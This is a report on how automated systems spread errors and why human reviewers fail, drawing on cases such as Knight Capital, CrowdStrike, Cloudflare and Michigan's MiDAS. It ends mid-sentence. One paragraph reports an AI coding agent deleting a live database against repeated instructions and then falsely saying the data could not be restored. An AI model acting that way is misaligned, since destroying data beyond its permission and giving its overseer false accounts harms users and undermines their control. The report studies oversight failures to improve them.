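The technician did get the operation paused when he saw reporters and onlookers too close to the vessel. The supervisor agreed to move them back about a block on each side. Everyone could see where the crowd was standing, while the warning about the load contradicted a calculation that nobody checked by weighing the box.

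According to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, the supervisor pressed the detonation button himself. An ATF interview summary with the names removed seems to describe a bomb technician doing so. In either case, the supervisor had authorised the detonation, since he had agreed to the plan and added up the weights.

The squad's experience had given it little reason to doubt its estimates. The log of the vessel's 40 earlier detonations recorded the weight of most of the charges, but not of the material being destroyed. Technicians told investigators that those earlier loads had been small, so an estimate that was wrong by a factor of three would have done no damage and nobody would have noticed the error.

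In its *Update On Explosion Involving Illegal Fireworks on 27th Street* (2021), the LAPD blamed human error. It announced 13 corrective actions, including a ban on using the vessel to destroy explosives on site in residential areas. NBC Los Angeles reported in *4 LAPD bomb squad members disciplined for June 2021 explosion* that four squad members faced discipline.

Requiring the squad to weigh the load before firing whenever any technician had doubts about it would have helped more than requiring another person's approval. As with a suspicious cabin bag, weak evidence would be enough to stop the process, which would resume only on new evidence. An automatic lock could enforce this rule by disabling the firing button until somebody enters a measured weight below the vessel's limit. The lock could block the detonation, but only a person could release it. The limit would have to come from the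 manufacturer, because a lock set to the squad's own limit of 40 pounds would have allowed a load of 39.85 pounds.

### Declaring land safe

The most consequential decision in mine clearance comes at the end, when somebody declares a field safe. Farmers then plough it, and a missed mine can kill someone years later.

*Land Release Research Agenda* (Rabie and Basto, 2026) describes how organisations reach that decision. In a non-technical survey, teams interview residents and study images without entering dangerous ground. They classify an area as confirmed hazardous if they have direct evidence, such as a visible mine, and as suspected if the evidence is only indirect, such as an old trench. Teams then investigate the ground in a technical survey, using detectors, machines or animals. Clearance teams find and remove or destroy the explosives.

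The aim of land release is to apply "all reasonable effort" to remove every presence or suspicion of explosives, and each country's mine action authority defines what this means. The International Mine Action Standards recently added drone and satellite sensing to their standard on land release, which allows images to support a decision. People still have to judge whether the evidence is good enough. They decide what an object in an image is, where to draw the boundary and whether the search meets the national definition. Authorities also have to approve the technology, which is difficult because it has no commonly accepted tests. Rabie and Basto consider which checks would make such images credible evidence for releasing land to be an open research question.

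An image can give good evidence that a mine is present, but much weaker evidence that none is. Cameras can't see buried mines, and they miss some on the surface. In the trial that Crowther and Shepel describe, the organisers placed 33 real but explosive-free munitions in two test areas. All seven organisations searched the area that held 27 of them, but only three searched the other. Across both areas, the two best systems each found more than 55% of the targets. In the area with 27, the best result for objects on the surface was 78%, and no system reliably found buried plastic mines. Mines may be even harder to find in real fields, because the organisers had placed the objects only a day earlier and disturbed soil probably revealed some of the buried ones.

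Suppose a field has ten mines, all on the surface, and a drone system has a 78% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The system then has about a 92% chance of missing at least one. It could still save a great deal of work by showing a survey team where to start, but releasing the rest of the field based on its results alone would be reckless.

On the ground, a person with a metal detector has the opposite problem, too many false alarms. Rabie and Basto report up to 100 for each real item. Deminers can rule out some signals by looking, brushing away soil or using a magnet, but they have to dig up the rest. Digging gives them new evidence, as opening a bag does for an airport officer, but the officer seldom runs much risk. Most of the deaths that operators reported to an accident database for 1977 to 2024 occurred while deminers investigated signals by hand. Fewer false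 alarms would therefore save lives as well as time, if the detector didn't miss more mines as a result.

### The study in Ukraine

Htut's *AI and Non-Technical Survey* examines how Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines in Ukraine, uses AI to help analyse drone images. The software marks possible mines and other munitions, and a person then labels each mark as confirmed, suspect or removed. If the reviewer wrongly removes the mark for a real mine, that mine may fall outside the boundary that clearance teams later use.

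In the year from March 2024, the charity used the software on 13.4% of its survey sites. Those sites accounted for 76.4% of the confirmed hazardous area, but Htut doesn't claim the software caused this. Teams may have chosen the software for places where they expected many mines. The company that sells the software supplied the usage data, which could count an area twice if a clearance team analysed it again after the survey. For September 2024, the area attributed to the software was larger than the charity's total for that month.

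Htut also compared a team that used the software with one that didn't for about six weeks in 2025. The teams worked almost the same number of hours in different, randomly assigned villages. Each team found two hazardous areas.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total person-hours | 323.5 | 326 |
| Person-hours spent flying drones | 13.5 | 27 |
| Person-hours spent analysing drone images | 44.5 | 46 |
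| Confirmed hazardous area | 18,655 m² | 39,072 m² |

The team with the software confirmed about twice the area per hour worked, but it also spent twice as long flying drones. Per person-hour of flying, the two teams confirmed similar areas, about 1,380 square metres without the software and 1,450 with it. The software didn't reduce the time spent analysing images. Each team had only two hazardous areas, so differences between the villages could explain the whole result.

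Htut measures accuracy by the share of land that a team confirmed as hazardous, and on that basis calls the team with the software 2.85 times more accurate. This is a poor measure because nobody checked what was in the ground. A team can confirm a larger area by finding more mines, working in a more heavily mined village or drawing looser boundaries. Looser boundaries would make the survey worse, since clearing a hazardous area can take months or years. A better test would be to have both teams survey the same land, then compare their maps with what clearance teams later find.

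### How stated uncertainty helps a deminer

Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology are developing models that estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. According to DroneXL, noisy or unclear sensor data raises the uncertainty score, which the deminer receives with the prediction.

A low-confidence detection may still be a mine, so the operator uses it to decide where to gather more evidence before anyone walks there, for example by flying lower or using a different sensor. If the second image shows a tin can, the team may avoid a dangerous excavation. DroneXL claims that the confidence score will keep deminers alive for longer, but cites no experiment on whether they make better decisions with it.

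The uncertainty score may be even more useful where the model has found nothing. A map that marks only detections leaves both a bare field and tall grass blank, although the camera could see the soil only in the bare field. If the map also showed where the view was poor, the survey team could treat the grass as unsearched. But the model can also be wrong with high confidence. A plastic mine buried under bare soil may not show even in a clear image, so low uncertainty there means only that the camera saw nothing on the surface.

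## How wrong automated decisions spread before anyone notices

Software can repeat the same wrong decision thousands of times a minute, so the damage depends heavily on how long people take to notice the error and stop the software.

### Counting wrong decisions

If a system makes *r* wrong decisions an hour, then

wrong decisions = *r* × (*D* + *S*).

Here *D* is the detection delay and *S* is the further time until the wrong decisions stop. A system that handles 10,000 cases an hour and gets 1% of them wrong makes 100 wrong decisions an hour. If somebody notices after eight hours and needs another hour to stop it, it will have made 900 wrong decisions. The rate is rarely steady. A programming fault often starts suddenly and affects every case of a certain kind, so an error rate measured before the fault can't be used to estimate the damage.

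Irreversible harm needs a separate count because many decisions become irreversible only after a delay, *g*, though for a share trade *g* is practically zero. If people cancel the pending decisions when they stop the system, the number of wrong decisions that do lasting harm is about *r* × (*D* + *S* − *g*), or zero if *g* is longer than *D* + *S*. Suppose an agency sends 50 wrong demands for money a day and collects after 30 days. If it stops and cancels them after 25 days, 1,250 people have received a wrong letter but nobody has lost money. If it stops after 100 days, it has sent 5,000 wrong letters and collected on 3,500 of them.

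Random checks help people detect errors sooner. If people check a share *s* of all decisions and recognise a wrong one with probability *c*, the system makes on average 1/(*sc*) wrong decisions by the time they find the first. If they check 1% of decisions and recognise half of the wrong ones they check, the average is 200, however fast the system works. A system that makes 50 wrong decisions a day reaches 200 in four days. One that makes 1,500 a second gets there in a fraction of a second, and even if someone noticed immediately, it would make another 450,000 if stopping it took five minutes. Better detection therefore helps slow systems most, while fast systems need a way to stop automatically.

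### What keeps errors hidden

A computer crash is easy to notice, but a wrongly refused benefit looks the same in an agency's records as a correctly refused one. If managers count closed cases, a rise in errors can even look like a rise in productivity.

The people affected usually know that something is wrong, but officials may not believe them. Guilty and innocent people both deny fraud, so an official who thinks that 95% of the accused are guilty learns little from any single denial. The total number is more informative. If complaints or successful appeals double after a software change, the change is a likely cause, but officials will miss the increase unless someone tracks the totals.

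Warnings can also reach people when no one is responsible for acting on them. When a message goes to a whole department, each recipient may assume that a colleague will deal with it.

The delay grows when other systems treat the output as fact. A fraud finding may pass to a debt collector, a tax office and a credit agency, and a correction then has to reach all of them. Someone who sees the same debt in three databases may also mistake the copies for three independent confirmations.

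### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in its order router, the software that split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings.

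In 2003, Knight Capital stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Two years later, it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a parent order was filled, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program, which reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the parent orders were filled because the counter no longer stopped it.

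The router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with unwanted long and short positions totaling about $6.65 billion. Other investors also gained or lost money. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

The first warning came an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit, fell behind during heavy trading and couldn't block orders.

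Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

Nobody could have approved 1,500 trades a second, and a single trade would have looked normal, but a person could have checked the installation. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check could have identified the missed server. A program that compares the files on all eight servers would be more reliable than a tired technician, though someone would still have to refuse to start trading until the files matched.

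Once trading had started, only an automatic limit could have kept the loss small. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have stopped orders within one second. A limit that low might have blocked legitimate trading too. A $100 million limit would still have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, and Knight would have lost about $7 million if the losses had grown evenly.

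An even better rule is that a broker should never trade more shares for an order than the customer ordered, which requires no estimate of what is normal. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router didn't receive that information.

A staged release tests a change only if the change is in use during each stage. Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the exchange's program began only on 1 August, and the orders that used the code arrived at all eight servers that morning. The earlier stages therefore couldn't reveal the missed server.

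Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that looks for signs of an attack on customers' computers. CrowdStrike frequently sends out small files that specify which patterns of behaviour Falcon should look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released one such file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, by the count in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, the file put more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, or about 100,000 a minute.

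CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an instruction in the file for Falcon to examine a 21st item of data when the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read past the end of the list, which crashed the whole computer because this part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows.

The mismatch had existed since February. It did no harm at first because every earlier file and every test file accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon did not need to read it. The automatic validator that checked each new file was also designed on the assumption that there would be 21 items.

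A human reviewer would probably have approved the file, because it had passed validation and four earlier sets of patterns of the same type had caused no trouble. CrowdStrike lists its trust in the validator and these earlier successes among its reasons for releasing the file. Reading the file more carefully would hardly have helped, since it matched its specification and the fault was in the program that interpreted it. But computers crashed almost as soon as they used the file, so a reviewer who insisted on seeing it run on one ordinary Windows machine would have found the fault.

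CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent the pattern files to everybody at once, because they were meant for responding quickly to new threats. Even customers who stayed behind on program versions therefore could not delay the file that crashed the program.

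Withdrawing the file prevented further crashes but didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Many couldn't stay running long enough to download a correction, so people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the outage began. The remaining gap of about 1% was within the normal weekly variation. In an outage like this, the harm depends on how long each computer stays down, so a quick way to restore crashed computers would have helped more than withdrawing the file sooner.

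### Cloudflare's bot filter

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies and filters out unwanted requests. One filter uses a machine learning model to give each request a bot score, which indicates whether a program or a person sent it, and customers can use the score to block bots. The model relies on a file that lists the traits, or features, to consider. Because attackers change their methods quickly, Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

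On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions in the database that produces a file of features for its traffic software. A query then began to return duplicate entries, and the file doubled in size. The software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. When it received a file with more than 200, it crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages (Cloudflare, 2025).

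The first errors reached Cloudflare's customers at 11:28, and an automatic test detected them three minutes later. But Cloudflare didn't stop sending out new files until 14:24, almost three hours after the errors began.

Engineers spent most of that time finding the cause. They suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault, and because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to fail at about the same time.

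The fault was harder to recognise because Cloudflare was updating its database gradually. Every five minutes, the query produced a good or bad file depending on whether it ran on an old or updated part of the database. Cloudflare did not release these files gradually, so each one, good or bad, went to the entire network.

An approver would have had to check 288 files a day. Someone who compared each file with the previous one could have noticed when the file doubled in size, but a program can make the same comparison every time and keep using the last good file if the new one looks wrong. Cloudflare now plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users. Someone approving the database change would have been less likely to catch the problem, because the new permissions worked as intended and the problem arose in a query elsewhere that relied on the old ones.

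Some customers still used an older version of the traffic software, which didn't crash. Instead, it gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also blocked people. This failure was harder to notice than an error page because the filter appeared to be working. Reporting that there was no score would have been safer, because each customer could have decided in advance whether to admit or block unscored visitors.

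Most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel to intervene themselves, because its login page used another Cloudflare product that had failed in the same outage.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's system made errors far more slowly than the other three, but it ran for almost two years. MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, began handling unemployment claims in October 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS sent a claimant a questionnaire when her claim differed from an employer's wage records. If she didn't answer within 10 or 14 days, it recorded intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if she also stated that she hadn't meant to give false information.

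If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent her a demand for repayment with interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If she didn't pay, it started to intercept her tax refunds, and her wages could also be garnished.

MiDAS itself created some of the differences between claims and wage records. According to an earlier opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system averaged a person's income over a quarter and assigned the average to every week. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the seven for which she truthfully reported no earnings.

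In 2017, the state finished reviewing 62,784 penalty cases that nobody had appealed. The computer had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those, according to MIRS News Service (2017). That is about 34,000 wrong findings, or roughly 50 a day.

Other published error rates cover different groups of cases. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a state audit in which only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, but people who appeal are more likely to be innocent than people who don't. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a reversal rate of 47.5% in an interim count from a group of about 28,000 cases. A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant was entitled to the money, because someone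 who misreports her wages by mistake has been overpaid without committing fraud.

The design of MiDAS suppressed complaints that could have exposed its errors. Many of the accused had moved house or no longer checked the agency's website because they had stopped claiming benefits, and MiDAS treated people who didn't respond as guilty.

People who did object reached officials who couldn't help. In its later ruling on summary judgment, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan says that the head of the collections unit had no power to stop collection. Her staff told callers who disputed a finding to hang up and call customer service. The head of the policy unit testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud, but that nobody acted on his advice. FOX 17 (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, although it had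 started growing before MiDAS began. The agency's director said she had not known of any "issues", but in August 2015 she had the automatic findings switched off after staff told her the system found fraud too often.

Switching the system off didn't undo its earlier findings. The agency took $5,983.71 from one plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, in tax refunds and wages, and the deductions continued until July 2016. Another plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, discovered from her credit report that she owed $34,475, of which $28,380 was a penalty. In January 2017, the agency used the finding against her to oppose canceling the debt in her bankruptcy. The employees who assembled the files for such cases didn't check whether the findings were correct.

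The four remaining plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* lost money only months or years after the fraud finding, according to an appeal court's 2023 opinion (FindLaw). In the model's terms, *g* was long. If the agency had noticed the errors in the first weeks and cancelled the findings, these people would have lost nothing. The agency eventually announced $20.8 million in refunds, and in January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

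Michigan's system is the clearest argument for an approval step, because its decisions did not need to be fast. The 40,195 cases came to about 87 per working day, which six examiners could have decided at half an hour each.

Adding examiners wouldn't have been enough, because the staff who decided some cases used the same rules as the computer, including the one that treated a missing answer as fraud. To correct the errors, examiners would have needed permission to ask employers for weekly wages and to conclude that a claimant had made an honest mistake.

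The consulting firm CSG had advised the agency to let MiDAS recommend decisions and have an examiner review them. But a manager would have had to approve any decision in which the examiner disagreed with the computer, so agreeing would have been less work. CSG also called for an end to the staff's reluctance to find fraud. MiDAS stayed in use after 2015, but Government Technology reports that a person now has to verify each fraud finding.

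### Robodebt and a deleted database

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar averaging error on a larger scale. From 2015, the government compared people's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, with the fortnightly income they had reported while on benefits. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no payslips, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits would seem to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment. The government demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people before it abandoned the method in November 2019. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called it "neither fair nor legal". An official with a claimant's payslips would have seen the error, but the scheme saved money by removing that work. The problem was detected with hardly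 any delay, since government lawyers had raised doubts in 2014, before the scheme started. Almost all of the harm came from the years that officials took to stop a scheme they had reason to think was unlawful.

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but nothing technically prevented it from deleting the data. An enforced approval step would very likely have prevented the deletion, because it would have shown Lemkin a single rare command with an obvious effect, and he had already made clear that he would refuse. The agent also told him that the data couldn't be restored, which he found to be false when he tried. Replit later announced that it would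 separate test databases from live ones so that an agent's mistakes during development couldn't affect real data.

### Releasing a change to a few cases first

A person approving each output could have prevented the harm in Michigan, and probably the deletion of Lemkin's database. At Knight and Cloudflare, the outputs came too fast for a person to approve each one, and at CrowdStrike, the fault wasn't visible in what an approver would have read. In cases like these, a staged release can reveal the error while its effects are still small.

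If a faulty change makes each computer fail with probability *p*, the chance that a first stage of *n* computers shows at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

CrowdStrike's file crashed nearly every affected computer that used it, so releasing it to a handful first would have revealed the fault. Starting with 1% of the 8 million would have needlessly crashed 80,000 computers. Rarer faults require a larger stage to detect. If a fault affects 1 computer in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000. It therefore makes sense to start with very few computers and widen the release in several steps, as CrowdStrike has done since the incident.

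Each stage of the release also has to last long enough for faults to appear, and a person or a program has to check for them. A crashed computer can't report that it has crashed, so a missing report should count as a failure. The release should widen only after the computers in the current stage have confirmed that they are working.

The same method works for decisions about people, but it would be unfair to let the first few hundred claimants suffer the errors. An agency can instead run the new system without letting its findings take effect while examiners investigate the same cases in full. If 85% of MiDAS's findings were wrong, examiners would probably have found about 17 errors in the first 20 cases.

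### Automatic limits on rate and loss

A staged release doesn't help if the fault appears later, when the data change or old code becomes active. An automatic limit can still stop the system after a set number of actions or a set loss. The US market access rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The SEC (2013) brought its first case under the rule against Knight, which paid a $12 million penalty.

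Somebody has to choose the threshold, which involves the same trade-off as setting a scanner's alarm. Suppose a limit wrongly halts a broker's trading once a month and each halt costs $50,000. The halts would cost $600,000 a year, so the limit would pay for itself if it prevented one loss like Knight's in about 750 years.

Limits on volume don't stop errors that occur at a normal pace. MiDAS didn't process an unusual number of cases in any one hour, so the agency would have needed a limit based on results. For example, it could have suspended automatic findings once judges had overturned more than half of the first 20 that were appealed. Appeals aren't a random sample, so this rule might have stopped a system that was mostly right, but a pause of a few weeks to investigate would have done the state little harm. Random checks avoid that bias. In the Subaru recall, a routine sampling inspection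 found the missing welds within about five days.

### Stopping first and finding the cause later

During an incident, the people who can stop a system often want to understand the problem first. At Knight, each minute of investigation cost about $10 million on average. It is better to stop first whenever waiting would do more harm than stopping, and to decide beforehand which systems this applies to. The people on duty need the authority to stop the system, which the head of collections in Michigan lacked. They also need a control that works during the failure, unlike the control panel that Cloudflare's customers couldn't open.

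Cloudflare plans to add more switches that turn off a single feature across its whole network. Such a switch could have restored most traffic on 18 November, though it would also have let in more bots. But the engineers thought they were under attack, so they were unlikely to switch off a security filter. A list of recent changes might have led them to the cause sooner, since Cloudflare had changed the database permissions only 23 minutes before the first errors.

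Undoing recent changes is usually a good first response, but it made things worse at Knight, where removing the new code brought back an older version that misread the flag. An organisation can rely on restoring an earlier version only if it has tried doing so, with current data, before an emergency. Cloudflare's engineers tested an old version of the file before they sent it out, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, six minutes after they stopped the bad files.

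Undoing automated decisions about people requires tracing where each decision went. If Michigan had kept a list of every office that received a fraud finding, it could have told all of them in August 2015 to suspend collection until it had reviewed the case. When the state's unemployment agency announced a legal settlement, it committed to keep delaying collection while an appeal is pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). This lengthens *g* for people who object, but not for those who never received the notice.

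### When a system has to act faster than people

When a system can't wait for human approval, people can still set the limits within which it acts. Malicious software can spread through a company in minutes, and a broker that paused to approve each order would lose its customers. This need for speed is the usual objection to human approval, and it is a good argument against approving individual outputs in such systems. But people can decide in calm conditions how much an order router may lose, how many computers a new file may reach in its first hour and what happens when the system exceeds either limit. They can also decide whether it may start again.

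A limit set in advance may halt a system just when the system is most useful, because the people who set the limit can't foresee every situation. Trading volume rises sharply in a market panic, for example, as do blocked requests in a real attack. One remedy is to slow the system before stopping it. If a security filter suddenly blocks ten times as many visitors as usual, it could give new visitors an extra test instead of refusing them while an engineer checks whether the attack is real.

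Claims of urgency should also be checked. CrowdStrike says its file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so an hour's delay would probably have mattered little. Michigan was trying to recover money it had paid out months earlier. A company that sometimes faces an attack in progress can shorten the first stage from an hour to ten minutes in those cases. It shouldn't skip the stage, because an urgent file is more likely than a routine one to contain a mistake.

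A person usually has more time to decide whether to restart a system than whether to stop it, because a stopped system makes no more wrong decisions, though customers may still be waiting. Before she allows a restart, she needs either an explanation of the fault or a version known to work. She should also restart gradually. At Cloudflare, the correct file was in place by 14:30, but so many customers then tried to log in that the control panel became slow and unreliable again from 14:40 until 15:30.

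## Why reviewers approve without checking, and what helps

Staged releases and automatic limits reduce the number of decisions that need a person, but someone still has to approve a restart or an irreversible command. The approval prevents harm only if the reviewer examines the case and is willing to reject it. Reviewers fail to do this for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

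### Automation bias in experienced radiologists

A reviewer with automation bias accepts the machine's output even when she could have checked it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of the size of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

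| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI. Radiologists who used a real product for months might learn when to doubt it or come to trust it even more.

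The bias also affects people who can see the problem. The Straits Times mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

### A failing AI that few physicians noticed

The mammogram experiment mixed wrong suggestions with right ones. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI system breaking down altogether. The 48 participants included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of its recommendations.

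The researchers had edited the recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first ten recordings, 60% in the next ten, then 50%, and finally none. In the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half first had to classify the sound on their own, and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and the researchers expected it to help people catch the AI's errors.

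Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI alone in the first block and better than it in the other three. In those three, however, they did worse than the second group had done before seeing the AI's recommendations. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the errors there and accepted the other 42%.

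Forming their own view first didn't help participants. In the last block, those who had done so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unassisted accuracy had not declined significantly, so on balance they were replacing correct answers with wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgment had fallen faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question themselves instead of the AI.

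Afterwards, only six of the 48 said without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported a decline.

This was a laboratory task without a patient or a medical history, and the AI's reliability always fell in the same order, so fatigue may have contributed to the result. The result is also weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm, because each block had ten recordings and each group had 24 people. By contrast, in the two experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged simulated criminal cases, and wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgment. Asking reviewers for their own judgment first may therefore work for some tasks, but a hospital should test it before relying on it.

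Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers also monitor the system, for example by tracking changes in how often it reports a condition. That check would have missed the worst failure in their own experiment. Half of the recordings in each block were abnormal, and in the last block the AI classified all five normal heart sounds as abnormal and all five abnormal ones as normal. It therefore reported the right number of abnormal hearts even though all ten classifications were wrong. Regularly testing the AI on recordings with known diagnoses would have exposed the fault immediately.

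### Reviewers who see only what the machine sees

People can also fail to correct errors because they lack the information to spot them. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, most of them students, to predict how well American high school students had done in a maths test. They received nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject, and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The two sources gave nearly identical recommendations. The recommendation counted as the prediction for 108 participants, while the other 184 could adjust it first.

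These 184 participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they weren't simply approving what they saw. But their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the group that couldn't make changes. They also corrected large errors less than small ones. When a recommendation was off by at least 26 percentiles, they changed it 60% of the time, by an average of 9.6 percentiles. When the error was smaller, they changed it 64% of the time, by an average of 11.3 percentiles.

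Sele and Chugunova conclude that the reviewers failed as an emergency brake. However, the participants had the same nine facts as the model and never learned the true results. The largest errors concerned students who did far better or worse than their profiles suggested, and participants couldn't identify those students from the profiles. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about reviewers who lack independent information than about careless reviewers. Participants who changed a recommendation also moved it about 0.9 percentiles less when it came from the model than when it came from another person, which is a small sign of automation bias.

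Cognitive forcing has the same limitation. A physician who listens to a recording before seeing the AI's answer forms her own opinion, but she bases it on the same recording the AI used.

### Rare errors

Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 1 in 10 did, and 30% when 1 in 100 did.

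A later series of experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people could still distinguish the targets equally well but demanded stronger evidence before reporting one. This makes sense for someone who wants to be right as often as possible. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, she should reject an output only when what she sees is at least

(1 − *p*) / *p*

times as likely for a wrong output as for a correct one. At *p* = 50% this ratio is 1, and at *p* = 1% it is 99. The rule treats both mistakes as equally bad. If approving a wrong output does 99 times as much damage as rejecting a correct one, the required ratio at *p* = 1% falls back to 1. Reviewers of dangerous actions should therefore be much quicker to reject than the rarity of errors suggests, but the experiments indicate that they drift the other way.

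### Why a more accurate machine can weaken review

As a machine improves, its errors become rarer, and paying people to look for them becomes more expensive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company might respond by delaying the better AI, using it without reviewers and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

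Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. Suppose that a reviewer who makes a share *e* of full effort catches a share *e* of the machine's errors, and that each case costs her the equivalent of ½*e*² dollars in effort. Her employer can't observe her effort, so it pays her *R* dollars for every correct final output. If the machine is wrong with probability *p*, the output is correct with probability 1 − *p* + *pe*, and her expected gain is

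*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − ½*e*².

She does best by choosing *e* = *Rp*. To get half of full effort from her, the employer has to pay $5 per correct output if the machine is wrong 10% of the time, $50 if it is wrong 1% of the time and $500 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. That effort costs her 12.5 cents. Nearly all the money pays for outputs that would have been correct without her.

Yin and colleagues show that if pay depends only on whether final outputs are correct, more elaborate rules may slow the growth in cost, but it still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Ordinary spot checks fail for the same reason, because a reviewer who approves everything will pass nearly all of them. The model assumes reviewers care only about money and effort. Many nurses and engineers also care about the outcome, so their attention probably declines less than the model predicts, but neither source measures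 by how much.

Reviewers' effort can also depend on what they believe about the machine. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge an AI's capability and adjust their effort accordingly. Their response can determine whether a better AI improves the joint result. The physicians who had read that their AI was 96% accurate may have misjudged it and adjusted their effort in the same way.

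A better machine also gives reviewers less practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model of the share of cases that people must work themselves to keep their skill constant:

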